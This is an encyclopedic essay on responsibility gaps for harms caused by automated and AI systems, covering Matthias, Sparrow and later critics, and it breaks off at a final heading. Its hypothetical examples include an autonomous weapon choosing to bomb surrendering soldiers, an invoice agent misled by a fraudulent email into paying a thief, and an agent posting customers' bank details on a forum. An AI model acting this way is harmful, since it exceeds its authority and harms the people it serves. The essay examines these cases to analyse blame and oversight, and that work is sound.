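# Responsibility Gaps for Decisions Made by Automated and AI-Driven Systems

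## What it means to be responsible for a machine's decision

A responsibility gap is a case in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm, yet no person, group or machine meets the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004, writing about machines that learn from experience and so behave in ways their makers cannot predict. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, diagnostic software and the systems that public agencies use to decide about benefits. They disagree about whether such gaps exist, partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings, and a person is often responsible for an accident in one sense but not in another.

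### Five senses of one word

Most taxonomies of responsibility go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1968 told the story of a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship. As Johnson recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, Hart used the word "responsible" for the captain's duty to his passengers, his part in the sinking, his sanity and his liability in court. The captain said that the winter storms were responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to automated systems. A simple accident, in which a delivery van runs into a parked car, is enough to show the differences between these senses.

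Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense of responsibility. On Porter and colleagues' account, a thing has it if it is a cause of the outcome, even if not the main one, so machines and weather can have it too. The driver's steering contributed to the dent, and perhaps so did a worn part and a wet road.

The duties of a role exist before anything goes wrong. The driver has a duty to watch the road, and the delivery firm has a duty to service its vans. Porter and colleagues hold that such duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A firm violates the last condition if it demands careful driving but sets a timetable that drivers can keep only by speeding.

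Suppose a driver crashes into someone's car, and the owner comes out and asks what happened. The driver owes an answer, and shrugging and walking off would be wrong whatever caused the crash. This obligation is called answerability. Duff (2009), who uses the example of a damaged car in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, separates answerability from blame by looking at the answers a driver might give. "I swerved to miss a child" is a justification. "The steering failed, though I maintain it properly" is an excuse. With either answer, the driver averts blame but concedes that he had something to answer for. A driver who had lost consciousness in an unforeseeable fit would instead be claiming that the collision was not his action at all.

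The driver is blameworthy when their answer is a bad one. If they simply were not paying attention, the owner's resentment and some form of censure are fair.

Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it does not always coincide with blame. If the driver was careless, the law may make the employer pay even though the employer did nothing wrong. If a defective steering part caused the crash, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it did everything possible to make the part safe. Conversely, a careless driver is to blame for the dent but, as Duff explains, has not committed criminal damage under English law, because that offence requires intention or recklessness. A court can therefore decide who pays for a machine's mistake without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

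### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions on blame. Under the control condition, people are responsible only for what they had suitable control over. Under the knowledge condition, they are responsible only if they knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and likely consequences. Duff illustrates both with a guest who knocks over a Ming vase. If a child charging down the hall knocked the guest into it, the guest lacked control. The guest lacked knowledge if the host had just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opened. In both cases the guest was a cause of the breakage but is not to blame for it.

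The knowledge requirement for responsibility has several parts. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John would plausibly have to know that he was starting a treadmill rather than switching on a light, that doing so was wrong or had the features that made it wrong, and that someone might get hurt. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. Most require only that the consequences be reasonably foreseeable, so John need not have pictured the broken arm.

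Ignorance does not always excuse a person. Suppose a conspicuous sign above the button had read "Caution: activates treadmill" and John never looked at it. Most philosophers would then blame him for the injury because he failed to read the sign. This is called derivative responsibility, because responsibility for the outcome comes from an earlier choice. Much of the later argument about machines depends on this idea, since a person who could not have foreseen or stopped a particular output may still have chosen to deploy the system. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that blame for the earlier failure also requires awareness at the time of that failure. If John was unaware then too, his blame would have to come from a still earlier failure. Applied strictly, this argument excuses far more people than common sense does. Philosophers who dislike that result mostly reply that unconscious beliefs,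 or the mere capacity to have found out, can satisfy the awareness requirement.

Software can make it hard to tell whether someone meets the knowledge condition for responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes judges in several US states who used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how a proprietary algorithm had produced them. Unlike John, who had a false belief about the button, a judge who relies on an unexplained score can notice that the explanation is missing. The judge's ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse, although noticing the missing explanation does not show the judge which scores are wrong.

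### Control without alternatives

Porter and colleagues take the control condition to require that the person could, practically speaking, have chosen not to be a cause of the harm. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think this requirement is too strong. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, they argue that responsibility requires only "guidance control". A person has guidance control when an action comes from their own mechanism of decision, meaning the psychological process that leads to the action, and that mechanism responds to reasons. The mechanism need not respond to every good reason, but it must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. A hypnotised person lacks guidance control because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it.

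The argument that responsibility does not require alternatives rests on a kind of thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. In the version Fischer (1999) gives in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Jones deliberates in a voting booth and votes for Gore. Unknown to him, a neurosurgeon called Black has put a device in his brain that would have forced him to choose Gore if it had detected an early neurological sign that he was about to choose Bush. The device never has to act. Jones could not have voted any other way, yet he seems fully responsible for his vote because he reached it by himself. He lacked what Fischer calls regulative control, the power to take a different path, but he had guidance control, which depends on the mechanism that actually produced the vote. That mechanism was his ordinary deliberation, which was open to reasons even though the device would have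 ensured a vote for Gore whatever the reasons.

Critics answer that Jones still had an alternative, because he could have shown the other neurological sign. Fischer replies that an involuntary flicker in the brain is too slight to ground responsibility, since adding an alternative in which Jones would not act freely cannot make him responsible for what he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out a harder objection, a dilemma about how Black could know what Jones was about to do. If the early sign guarantees the choice, then earlier causes had already fixed it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the choice, Jones may have been able to choose otherwise after all. Defenders have built more elaborate cases to escape the dilemma, and the dispute continues.

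Fischer's reasoning can be applied to automated decisions before the debate is settled. Suppose a program refuses a benefit claim, and an official approves the refusal because he dislikes the claimant. Had he tried to change the refusal, his terminal would have restored it. Fischer's reasoning suggests that his inability to change the outcome does not excuse him for approving it. It is less clear whether he is also responsible for the refusal itself, since it would have stood anyway. The reasoning does not help with the more common case of an employee who watches decisions being made but whose own judgement produces none of them.

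### Permission to override and the means to do it

The practical question is whether that employee could have stopped the machine, and "could" has two meanings. Override authority is permission, under the rules of the role, to stop or reverse the system's decision. Override ability is the time, information, skill and technical means to do so. For example, a bank's software that blocks payments it classes as fraudulent might wrongly block a customer's rent.

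| | Has override ability | Lacks override ability |
|---|---|---|
| Has override authority | An analyst may release any payment, and has the customer's file and an hour to read it. | A supervisor may release any payment, but has two seconds before each block becomes final. |
| Lacks override authority | A clerk can see the mistake and has a working release button, but the bank's rules forbid clerks to press it. | A temporary worker sees only the word "refused", with no button and no permission. |

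The analyst is the only one of the four whom the customer can blame without much further argument. The supervisor looks responsible on an organisation chart but fails the control condition for any particular payment, and if anyone is to blame, it is more likely to be whoever chose the two seconds. The clerk is harder to judge because she is physically able to put things right, so the control condition does not clearly excuse her, but her role obliges her not to. That duty may be excuse enough for a late rent payment, but if the block were stopping a payment for urgent surgery, many people would think she ought to break the rule.

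Work on human oversight makes much the same distinction. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that an overseer's capacity to intervene includes authority, meaning access or permission, as well as skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. They treat the time, effort and cost of intervening separately, and warn against giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor and intervene, which excludes a person who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement.

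Some obstacles don't fit neatly into either row of the table. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one of its principles that reviewers measured on throughput should not suffer in their careers for overriding decisions. A reviewer may be formally allowed to reverse any decision, but if she falls behind her targets each time she does, she is penalized for using that authority.

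Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers who are competent, trained and have sufficient authority. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), adding a person who cannot in fact overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

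### What a responsibility gap is, and why an earthquake leaves none

Even if the supervisor, the clerk and the programmers all have decent excuses, the customer may still feel that someone ought to be to blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case in which robust intuitions call for more responsibility than leading theories of moral responsibility can assign to the people and groups involved.

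Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on how much responsibility people bear, so finding one partly guilty engineer does not rule one out. One of the standard cases involves no computer. In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual who was seriously enough at fault. Da Silva counts such cases as possible gaps even if some of the people involved bear some responsibility, because their individual shares do not add up to what the disaster seems to call for.

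An earthquake can kill more people than a ferry company and leave no gap, provided that everyone had taken reasonable precautions. The theories assign no blame, and on reflection nobody expects them to. A survivor may understandably want a culprit, but Da Silva says that all sides in the debate would find it unreasonable to hold anyone morally responsible. (If a builder had skimped on the foundations, the builder is to blame in the ordinary way, and again there is no gap.)

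Johannes Himmelreich, whose 2019 conditions Da Silva discusses, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. For Himmelreich, a gap requires a "merely minimal agent" that does something for which no one is responsible, though a human who did the same thing would be. Floods and landslides do not create gaps because they are not even minimal agents. A program that refuses a claim arguably is one, and it is easy to compare with a human official. This seems to explain better than the mismatch account why machines trouble people in a way that earthquakes do not, because it gives a reason for the difference in intuition, which the mismatch account mostly just describes.

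The definition's reliance on intuition also lets a sceptic object that the theories assign more responsibility than they appear to, or that the demand for blame is misplaced. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, goes further and argues that the concept itself is defective and that we should replace it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

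### One gap or four

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also divide the concept, but along different lines. They argue that Matthias described only one of at least four problems with different causes, some much older than machine learning.

The culpability gap, which is the one Matthias had in mind, arises when no one is blameworthy. One example is an avoidable crash of a partly automated car. The driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers and the traffic regulator all influenced how the car behaved, and the car may also have learned from data that other drivers produced. Each may truthfully say that they could not have predicted or prevented what it did.

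A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to give her patient the reasons for a diagnosis, even when it is correct and nobody was harmed.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify their decisions to a public forum. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it failed, the contractors could not or would not explain why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this gap in accountability partly to outsourcing and trade secrecy, so it could arise even with a fully intelligible program.

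Their last category, the active responsibility gap, concerns future harm. It exists when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent such harm, or lack the capacity or motivation to do so. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effect on people's privacy is not her concern. Another is a soldier who knows the law of war but has had too little training on a new weapon to use it lawfully.

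In terms of the van and parked car example, the first of these gaps concerns blameworthiness, the next two concern answerability, and the last concerns the duties of a role. Many philosophers use "accountability" to mean being open to blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it to mean owing an explanation. They propose to address all four gaps together by designing for "meaningful human control", which requires that systems respond to relevant human reasons and that some person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

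Da Silva doubts that the four problems belong under one label. He accepts that a gap can concern answerability as well as blame, but he thinks the problems have different causes and may need different remedies. The examples support his point about remedies. A rule requiring contractors to explain their software would help a welfare claimant find out why her payments had stopped, but the victim of the car crash could receive an equally full explanation and still have nobody to blame.

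## The argument that nobody is responsible

Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps usually argue by elimination. They go through everyone who might be to blame for what a machine did and conclude that each lacked control over it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, call these philosophers pessimists and name Matthias, Robert Sparrow, Heather Roff and Roos de Jong among them. Critics mostly focus on Matthias's argument about machines that learn and Sparrow's argument about weapons that choose their own targets.

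### Matthias on machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together. His argument has five premises if read as an argument about blame alone.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives in the light of them.
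2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells the operator how the machine will react.
3. A machine that learns in use acquires reactions that the manual does not list and the manufacturer could not predict, so neither manufacturer nor operator has enough control over what it then does.
4. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine has information that the supervisor lacks or acts too fast for the supervisor to follow.
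5. Society will not give such machines up.

The first four premises imply that nobody is responsible for some of the things machines do. The fifth is that such cases will become more common, so morality and law must find a way to deal with them.

Matthias uses a candle to explain the role of the manual. A candle has no printed instructions, but everyone knows what it does. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a user could not expect and plan for an explosion.

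According to Matthias, programmers have gradually lost this kind of control. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any mistake. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she no longer decides the order of the steps but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to test it and watch what it does. If the network also learns by trial and error while in use, it keeps changing after testing ends. Some errors are then unavoidable, because the machine finds better ways of working only by trying things that may turn out badly, so an error is not by itself evidence of careless work.

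### The rover and the lift

Matthias tells two versions of a story about a Mars rover. In the first, a technician steers the rover from Earth. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias sees nothing strange in nobody being responsible, because society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost through taxes or insurance.

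In the second version, the rover steers itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image with an estimate of how difficult the crossing was. When it later sees a similar image, it uses that estimate to decide whether to go around the area. The rover again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the rover relied on records it had made on Mars, which were not part of his program.

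The lift serves a tall office building and adjusts its own parameters to the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually approach the shortest overall waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate matter.

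Neither example is ideal for his purpose. If the first rover's loss was an ordinary accident, it is hard to see why the second rover's loss calls for a culprit. Löhr observes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the lift worked as advertised, so a critic can attribute the missed meeting to bad luck. Few people will feel strongly that someone must be to blame for an executive's lateness, and without that intuition there is no gap on Da Silva's definition.

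Two of Matthias's other cases are more troubling. A robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. A program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas with no senior pathologist misdiagnoses a healthy patient with cancer. An injured child or a terrified patient does make people look for someone to blame. But in the cancer case, the designers had deliberately accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias says that this was the best they could do. That may well be true, but it justifies a risk they foresaw and does not show that they lacked control.

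Matthias discusses a similar difficulty in a footnote, where a manufacturer knows its products' error rate. He supposes that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He says this does not guarantee that no errors will occur, so it does not settle who is responsible when one does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make the related point that if an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average does something wrong, his good record does not make it an accident.

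The percentage is relevant to the knowledge condition, even though it does not identify who is at fault. A firm that installs 1,000 lifts with that record can expect about 30 to fall short, even if it cannot tell which ones or when. Because errors of this kind are foreseeable, the firm cannot claim complete ignorance. Matthias therefore also needs the claim that foreseeing a kind of error is not enough to make someone responsible when one occurs, which he mostly asserts in the footnote without arguing for it.

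### Sparrow on weapons that choose

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial for a war crime if an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The AI had a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face charges.

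Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. In practice, too, nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to a kind of weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

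Sparrow then considers the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns and chooses for itself may do things its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming the designers for this would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

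Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks the comparison works for a weapon that is merely inaccurate. But if the weapon selects its own targets, the officer's orders influence the attack without determining it, and she would be punished for a decision she did not control. He argues that the machine cannot be blamed either, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

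To show how all three could escape blame, Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier. Child soldiers make decisions that the officers who send them into battle do not fully control, so their killings are not simply someone else's responsibility. But they do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to be responsible themselves or to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects robots to reach this intermediate level of autonomy and doubts that they will ever get beyond it.

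Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that the middle region exists but deny that child soldiers belong in it. Their own example is the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings they carried out. Sparrow's interview *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots* (2010) offers a partial answer, which is that whoever conscripts children seems to be responsible for conscripting them rather than for what they do in battle. This is very hard to believe of Kony, but more plausible of a junior officer who is given a unit of children and ordered to use them. An officer who is given an autonomous weapon may be in much the same position.

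Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because it is unfair whatever the army does about blame. Blaming nobody wrongs the people whom the weapon kills unjustly, while blaming the officer may punish her for something she could not control. In the interview he adds that if armies use the weapons anyway, they must impose strict liability on commanders, meaning liability without proof of fault. Someone would then always be legally responsible, but Sparrow admits that the commander might have been unable to foresee or prevent the deaths.

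Sparrow agrees that the army could avoid this problem for a time by requiring a person to approve every attack. He expects this not to last, because combat will become too fast for human decisions and because the enemy can jam or destroy the communications link. Even when there is time to decide, approval depends on accurate information. Sparrow describes research on systems that turn a fighter pilot's radar and sensor data into moving icons, each marked as a probable friend or enemy. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if an icon is wrong, he may kill the wrong people even though he does his own job correctly. He has the authority and the physical means to hold fire, but lacks the information that would give him a reason to.

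### Unpredictable machines and autonomous ones

Simpson and Müller point out that Matthias and Sparrow describe different gaps. Matthias's gap arises because a machine adapts to its surroundings and nobody can fully predict it. Sparrow's arises because a machine acts for reasons of its own, though not competently enough to be responsible. A machine can have either property without the other. A worn artillery gun is unpredictable but makes no choices. The child assassin in Sparrow's example might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but could still choose to do something else.

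The difference matters because Sparrow does not think unpredictability alone creates a responsibility gap. In the interview he distinguishes three kinds of military robot. With a remote-controlled drone, the person at the controls is responsible. A robot that reacts automatically is like a landmine, and whoever placed it, ordered its use or designed it is responsible, however sophisticated its computer, so long as the robot has no consciousness or will. Only a robot that we would say made the decision itself leaves a gap, and Sparrow said that no military robot of the time came anywhere near that.

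Under this classification, the Mars rover and the lift belong in the same category as landmines. Sparrow's view implies that we should look for a responsible person in cases where Matthias says there is none, so the two arguments support each other less than their similar conclusions suggest.

Matthias's argument has the advantage of applying to machines that exist. But people often answer for unpredictable things they set going, and he has to explain why learning machines are different. Sparrow better explains why the officer might not be responsible, since we do often stop blaming one person for a result when someone else's free choice brought it about. But he doesn't explain when a machine's choice is free enough to have this effect. He says that the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious", which leaves a central part of his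 argument unexplained.

The argument also leaves room for abuse. Larry Medsker and Sumit Virmani argue in *The Accountability Vacuum* (AI Matters, 2026; also on AIhub) that people deflect responsibility when they describe a system's functional independence as moral agency. For example, when a company says "the agent decided," it may mean only that no employee was monitoring the system.

### Less control, or none

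Matthias says a gap exists where nobody has "enough control" over a machine to take responsibility for what it does. This definition sets a threshold, but much of his evidence shows only that control has decreased. He argues that the programmer's control shrinks with each new technique, and that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility". Control can shrink without falling below the threshold, and Matthias does not say where the threshold is.

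*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares two cases. In the first, a soldier shoots a terror suspect with a working pistol and is wholly or largely responsible for the death. In the second, he sends a semi-automatic drone to find the suspect, checks the result of its search and gives the order to fire, but the drone has found the wrong man because of a manufacturing fault. Most people would probably say that the soldier is less responsible in the second case, but not that he bears no responsibility.

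Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, also treat control as a matter of degree. They distinguish causal control, over what a system can do, from epistemic control, which is an understanding of how it will do it. Engineers exercise causal control when they give a self-driving car the ability to overtake, but they may have much less idea of how the car will use that ability on a given road. Learning weakens both kinds of control, but Porter and colleagues consider the loss of understanding more serious.

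They add that all delegation opens a gap of some kind, because even a human delegate may act against the delegator's wishes. But when an employee does something outrageous while carrying out a delegated task, the employee can take the blame that the manager does not deserve, whereas nobody takes it when the task is delegated to a machine. So the gap left by a machine is worth worrying about even if gaps are common. The engineers and the user may each keep some responsibility, but there may still be too little of it, as Da Silva suggests of the ferry disaster. This is a weaker claim than that nobody is responsible, but it is much easier to defend.

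Both versions depend on what the control condition requires. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* attributes to Matthias and Sparrow the view that, to be responsible, a person must still have control after setting events in motion. It rejects this view, arguing that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the result.

The argument also rests on a deeper assumption about what makes someone responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), distinguish two views. On the first, a person's capacities and control determine whether she is responsible, and resenting her is appropriate only if it fits those facts. The second, which descends from a 1962 essay by Peter Strawson, holds that our practices of resentment, gratitude and the like are what make people responsible. Oimann and Tollon attribute the first view to Sparrow and Roff, and they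 found no one who holds the second and believes in responsibility gaps. This is unsurprising, because if our practices determine who is responsible, we can close an apparent gap by adopting a fitting practice of blaming, say, the people who deploy the machine. Pessimists can reply that young children would not become blameworthy just because most people started blaming them, an objection Oimann and Tollon discuss.

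### Does the argument apply to language-model agents?

Matthias and Sparrow wrote long before anyone built AI agents on large language models. These agents plan and take actions, such as sending messages or changing files, with little step-by-step direction. The developer trains the model and then usually freezes its weights, so using the agent does not alter them. Löhr writes that chat apps adapt to people by adjusting their networks, but most now adapt by saving notes from earlier conversations and adding them to the text the model processes next time. The agent's behaviour depends on those notes, the documents and web pages it reads, and the tools it can use.

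The premise about learning in use is therefore false of most agents if it means that the software changes its own parameters, as the lift's did. Most agents are more like the rover, which learned by adding records to a database. Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay invoices. In March the agent reads an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves a note. In April it pays a large invoice into the new account, which belongs to a thief. The developer never saw the note and nobody at the firm wrote it, so both can say what the rover's programmer said about the records from Mars.

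But the firm has more control than the rover's programmer had. Its staff can read and delete the agent's notes, remove its access to payments, or require a person to phone the supplier before any bank details change. Frozen weights also help the developer. Porter and colleagues worry that copies of a learning system will diverge once they are in use, so that a safety test on one is weak evidence about the rest. Copies of a frozen model stay identical, and the developer can rerun a failed case with the same notes and documents, although random variation in the output may keep the failure from recurring. But frozen weights are no easier to read, so Matthias's point about the opacity of neural networks still applies.

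The premise about the manual seems to apply differently to agents, in a way that favours the pessimists. Unlike a candle, which does very few things, a general-purpose agent accepts almost any request in ordinary language, so nobody could list its reactions in advance. The developer can publish test results and warn against certain uses, but it never had a complete description of the agent's behaviour to hand over. Matthias argues that learning takes away control that a manual would otherwise have passed on, but with an agent much of that control was missing from the start.

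How well a person can supervise an AI agent depends on the job. Someone who reads an agent's draft letter before it goes out can supervise the agent quite well, but someone who has to approve the work of many coding agents at once may only have time to check whether the automated tests passed. Like Sparrow's pilot, she then relies on information that machines produced, perhaps including the agents' own summaries of what they did.

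Löhr thinks that chatbots also create another kind of gap. When a person makes a promise or states a fact, she owes it to the listener to keep the promise or to have told the truth. When a chatbot promises a customer a refund, the customer seems to be owed something in the same way, but the chatbot does not seem capable of being accountable. Löhr argues that we must either deny that chatbots really make promises or widen our idea of responsibility. He presents these gaps as arising with self-learning systems, but a chatbot with frozen weights can make the same promise, so the problem does not seem to depend on learning. The question is who owes the customer an answer, and it can arise even when nobody deserves blame.

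The last premise, that society will not give up such machines, has held up well as a prediction, but it doesn't excuse anyone. Matthias argues that tasks like planetary exploration and medical diagnosis are too complex for simple programs. But a firm could have a clerk pay its invoices, and if it chooses an AI agent because that is cheaper, it cannot claim it had no alternative.

Matthias told The Irish Times in *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss", but also that AI is "not our main problem". He was thinking of large companies that escape the rules ordinary people have to follow, and he mentioned Apple's €13 billion tax dispute and the manufacturers of "forever chemicals". Those companies are easy to identify, so if they have done wrong, the problem is that nobody holds them to account, which is different from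 the problem he described in 2004.

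## The view that builders and deployers are responsible all the same

Opponents of the pessimists think we should look at the choices people made before a machine did harm. People chose to build the machine and to put it to work, often knowing that something might go wrong, and they may be to blame for those choices even if they could do nothing by the time the harm occurred. Pessimists focus on the moment of harm, when they say nobody controlled the machine.

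### The drunk driver

A man drinks all evening, drives home and hits a cyclist. He was too drunk to control the car, but people don't accept this as an excuse, because he was sober when he started drinking with his car keys in his pocket. His responsibility for the injury is derivative, since it comes from an earlier choice that he did control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this indirect responsibility and point out that the person who made the earlier choice need not be the one who does the harm. Someone who sabotages a car may be to blame for the crash, even though somebody else was driving.

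This lets them extend the idea to machines. They call the designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators of an autonomous machine its "enablers". When a self-driving car hits someone, nobody is directly responsible, because there is no driver and the car is not a moral agent. But if the accident happened because the engineers were negligent, they are indirectly to blame for it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar argument with the example of a driver who has epilepsy. She knows she might have a seizure but drives anyway, and a few minutes later she has one and seriously injures a cyclist. She cannot control the steering wheel during the seizure, but she was able to weigh the risk before she set off. The chapter compares her to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car, who both go ahead knowing what sort of accident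 can happen.

These comparisons are weaker than they seem. The drunk driver had done something wrong before he met the cyclist, whereas putting a machine to work may be entirely reasonable. A careful, sober driver also takes a small risk of killing someone every time she drives, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that she is not to blame if the sun dazzles her and she has an accident. So people can inherit blame from an earlier choice only if it was bad as well as risky. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy because we imagine that her risk was high. If her doctors had told her that her medication made a seizure very unlikely, most people would judge her much less harshly. The owner of a self-driving car is more like a driver with that reassurance, since he probably relied on a manufacturer and a regulator who told him that the car was safe.

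### How much a deployer has to foresee

Someone who makes a bad choice is not to blame for everything that follows from it. In the earlier example, a firm's AI agent read a fraudulent email, saved a note about a supplier's new bank account and later paid a thief. What did the firm have to foresee to be responsible for the loss?

Responsibility cannot require that the firm could have foreseen the exact harm. Nobody at the firm could have predicted that particular email or payment, but the drunk driver could not have predicted which cyclist he would hit either, and this does not excuse him. Foreseeing that something may go wrong cannot be enough either, because something may go wrong with almost every tool. If it were enough, a firm that had tested its agent against fraudulent emails would be in the same position as a firm that had never thought about fraud.

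A more plausible standard, between these two, requires people to foresee the kind of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes this view. Its examples are civilian deaths from autonomous weapons and collisions between self-driving cars and cyclists, which it calls "dramatic but foreseeable". A user who does not know about such dangers should have known, because the role includes a duty to consider them. The firm would struggle to deny responsibility under this standard, since fraudsters often send emails about changed bank details.

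The difficulty is how broadly to describe a kind of harm. "Financial loss" would cover nearly any mistake by an invoice agent, while "a forged email in this supplier's usual style" would excuse nearly everyone. It seems sensible to choose a description from which people would have known what precaution to take. A firm that expects forged emails, rather than just "errors", knows that it should phone the supplier.

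Suppose the agent can't open a supplier's file, so it asks for help on a public forum and posts the file, which contains customers' bank details. The firm should have foreseen the harm if we describe it as "a data leak", but perhaps nobody foresaw it under the description "an agent asks strangers for technical support". Pessimists have a better case here, and the chapter concedes that there may be a responsibility gap where the consequences are unforeseeable. This concession matters most for general-purpose agents, which accept so many tasks that it is hard to list the ways they can fail. But once one firm has reported such an incident, others can foresee it and no longer have that excuse.

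### What a commander controls

The driver examples do not require control at the time of the harm. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, keeps the control condition and argues that a commander can satisfy it. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur otherwise. This must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a fluke does not count as control.

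In Himmelreich's example, a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. In similar situations it would have chosen a different target or none, so the commander did not control the bombing of these soldiers. She did control the broader outcome that the drone flies its mission and bombs either some targets or none. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome" and thinks that control over it helps make her responsible for taking the risk.

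Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but he is obviously responsible. Unlike the commander, the killer has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a second example. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die, but the rescue fails, and the climber and one ranger die. She has to answer for her decision even though the result was the opposite of what she wanted. Whether she is also to blame depends on the evidence she had and on whether she was negligent or reckless.

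The broader outcome includes missions on which the drone bombs nothing, so controlling it amounts to deciding whether to send the drone. The commander does have that control, though pessimists sometimes write as though she had none. But Sparrow wanted someone to hold responsible for the bombing of men who had surrendered, and Himmelreich accepts that, strictly speaking, the commander is not responsible for the bombing. He says that we have a clear intuition that she is responsible, but a much less clear one about what she is responsible for.

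This is easier to accept for the killer than for the commander. Whichever victim the killer's machine selects, the result is a murder. If one drone mission in ten thousand ends in an unlawful bombing, the commander has taken a one-in-ten-thousand risk, which she may be able to justify. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as within her control. He also limits his argument to commanders who can actually choose whether to deploy the weapon, so it does not cover an officer whose superiors order her to use it.

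### Blameless harm or indirect blame

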